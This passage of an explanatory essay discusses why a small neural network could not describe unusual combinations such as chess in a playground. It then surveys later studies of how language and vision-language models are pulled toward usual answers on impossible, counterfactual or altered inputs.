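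A simplified example shows how learned regularities could have this effect. In training, chess and the bedroom always go together, so the network can learn to produce "bedroom" partly from the number for chess. Suppose "bedroom" gets 2 points from that number and 2 from the number for Charlie in the bedroom, while "playground" gets 2 points from the number for Charlie in the playground and loses 2 if the game is chess. The original vector, with chess in the bedroom, gives "bedroom" 4 points and "playground" −2. The altered vector, with chess in the playground, gives them 2 and 0, so "bedroom" still wins. Hide-and-seek has three ordinary places, so its number might add no points to any of them and only subtract 2 from "street". With Charlie in the street, that subtraction cancels the 2 points "street" gets from his location, so every place scores 0 and none is favoured.

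Calvillo and colleagues offer two readings of the result. The first is that the network was right, because in its world someone who seems to be playing soccer in the playground is either not playing soccer or not in the playground, and its sentences were consistent with that. The second is that the network failed at its task, which was to describe the input. The second reading matters more for systematicity. A speaker who could not combine "chess" with "playground" could not state the rule that nobody plays chess there. People also often combine words against their usual associations, as in Phillips's example of a chair painted mango.

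The network can describe chess in the bedroom and hide-and-seek in the playground but not chess in the playground. Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted this kind of gap, and Frank and colleagues' position also predicts it. Calvillo and colleagues suggest that the regularities that let the network generalise elsewhere may have prevented it from describing these situations.

Two features of the experiment make that conclusion less secure. First, the altered vectors are incoherent in more ways than intended. Heidi's numbers for the four places add up to 1 before the edit but only 0.15 after it, which puts her almost nowhere even though she may be Charlie's opponent. Second, the network also receives the word it has just produced, and no training sentence combined "chess" with "playground", so it may have learned to avoid the combination from the sentences, regardless of the vectors. To separate the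 effect of the sentences from that of the vectors, an experimenter could withhold every training sentence that combines hide-and-seek with the playground, which is possible in this world, and see whether the network can still produce one.

The architecture may matter too. Calvillo and colleagues deliberately used a simple network without gates to study its vectors. They suggest that a world with less strict rules might help, since the network never received any sign that a rule could have exceptions. If the new world occasionally allowed chess in the playground, though, that combination would be rare rather than impossible. A more informative test would keep chess in the bedroom but relax the other rules, so that soccer sometimes happened in the playground and hide-and-seek in the street. A network that then described chess in the playground would have learned that games and places can vary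 separately.

### Untrained, rare, impossible

A combination can be new to a network in several ways. It may be possible but untrained, like the 28 withheld situations, which had ordinary belief vectors because they occurred in the observations. It may be rare, which makes its belief vector unreliable. If an event occurs in only ten of the 25,000 observations, an estimate of a true probability of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16. Or it may be impossible, in which case it has no belief vector and the experimenter has to invent one.

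Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, add a fourth category, the inconceivable. Baking a cake inside an oven is probable, inside an air fryer improbable, inside a freezer impossible and inside a sigh inconceivable. The 149 people they asked to sort such phrases did so very consistently. When others rated how likely the events were, impossible and inconceivable events both scored near zero, with no detectable difference. Probability ratings alone therefore cannot explain how people tell the two categories apart. Belief vectors have the same limitation because they consist only of probabilities.

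Language models can assign a higher probability to an impossible event than to an unlikely one. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to sentences such as "the cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" and the same sentence with "medication" in place of "guest". Only the guest could discover a cure, but "medication" fits the topic better. On pairs like this, every model they tested preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time. In one family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, neither larger size nor further training helped. The study tested only impossible sentences in which an object does something that requires a living being, and only models that had not been trained to be assistants.

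The models' internal vectors contain better information than these probabilities suggest. A model's output probability for a word depends on many things besides whether the event could happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of sentences from different categories, subtracted one sentence's internal vector from the other's, and averaged the differences. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the resulting directions separated the categories at least as well as the output probabilities did, including for pairs where the impossible sentence fitted the topic better.

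### The pull of the usual answer

The closest parallel in large models to Calvillo and colleagues' test uses pictures. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited images, for example to give a rabbit four ears, and tested whether 16 models that process both images and text could count such features. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number, much as the small network named the usual place, but unlike that network they were right about half the time.

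Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy only to 53.8%. Letting four of them reason before answering added 3.8 percentage points. Alzahrani and colleagues increased 14 models' attention to the relevant part of the image, which added 3.3 points. They conclude that the models have the evidence but underuse it. But this gain accounts for little of the gap, even though they chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

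Similar errors occur when the right answer is unusual but possible. For example, many models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to be there to be washed. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 500 everyday questions in which a common association conflicts with a condition in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%. Newer models have replaced all four. Gemini's low error rate shows that a network trained on common patterns can usually override them. *BrainBench* (2026) reports much lower accuracy, 40% on average, for puzzles with an unstated physical constraint of this kind.

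Other tests change the rules. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% when the problems contained rules contrary to fact. A model with 3 billion weights fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested whether six larger models could work out the consequences of imaginary premises. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but were still far from perfect.

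Some of these errors persist when the question is repeated. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models each question about the effects of public policies ten times. Taking the most common answer raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake, especially where the true effect was counter-intuitive. Models can also depend on familiar wording. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models solved well-known probability puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse when a different story disguised the same problem. Explicit reasoning generally made them more robust on counter-intuitive problems.

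Language models can therefore often do what the small network never did, although they are still biased towards the usual answer. Their training text may be part of the reason. Lepori and colleagues point out that the internet over-represents unlikely events and contains a lot of fiction, so a language model learns from a world whose rules have many exceptions. This fits Calvillo and colleagues' suggestion about looser rules. However, language models also differ from their network in size and architecture, and none of these studies varied the amount of fiction in the training text.
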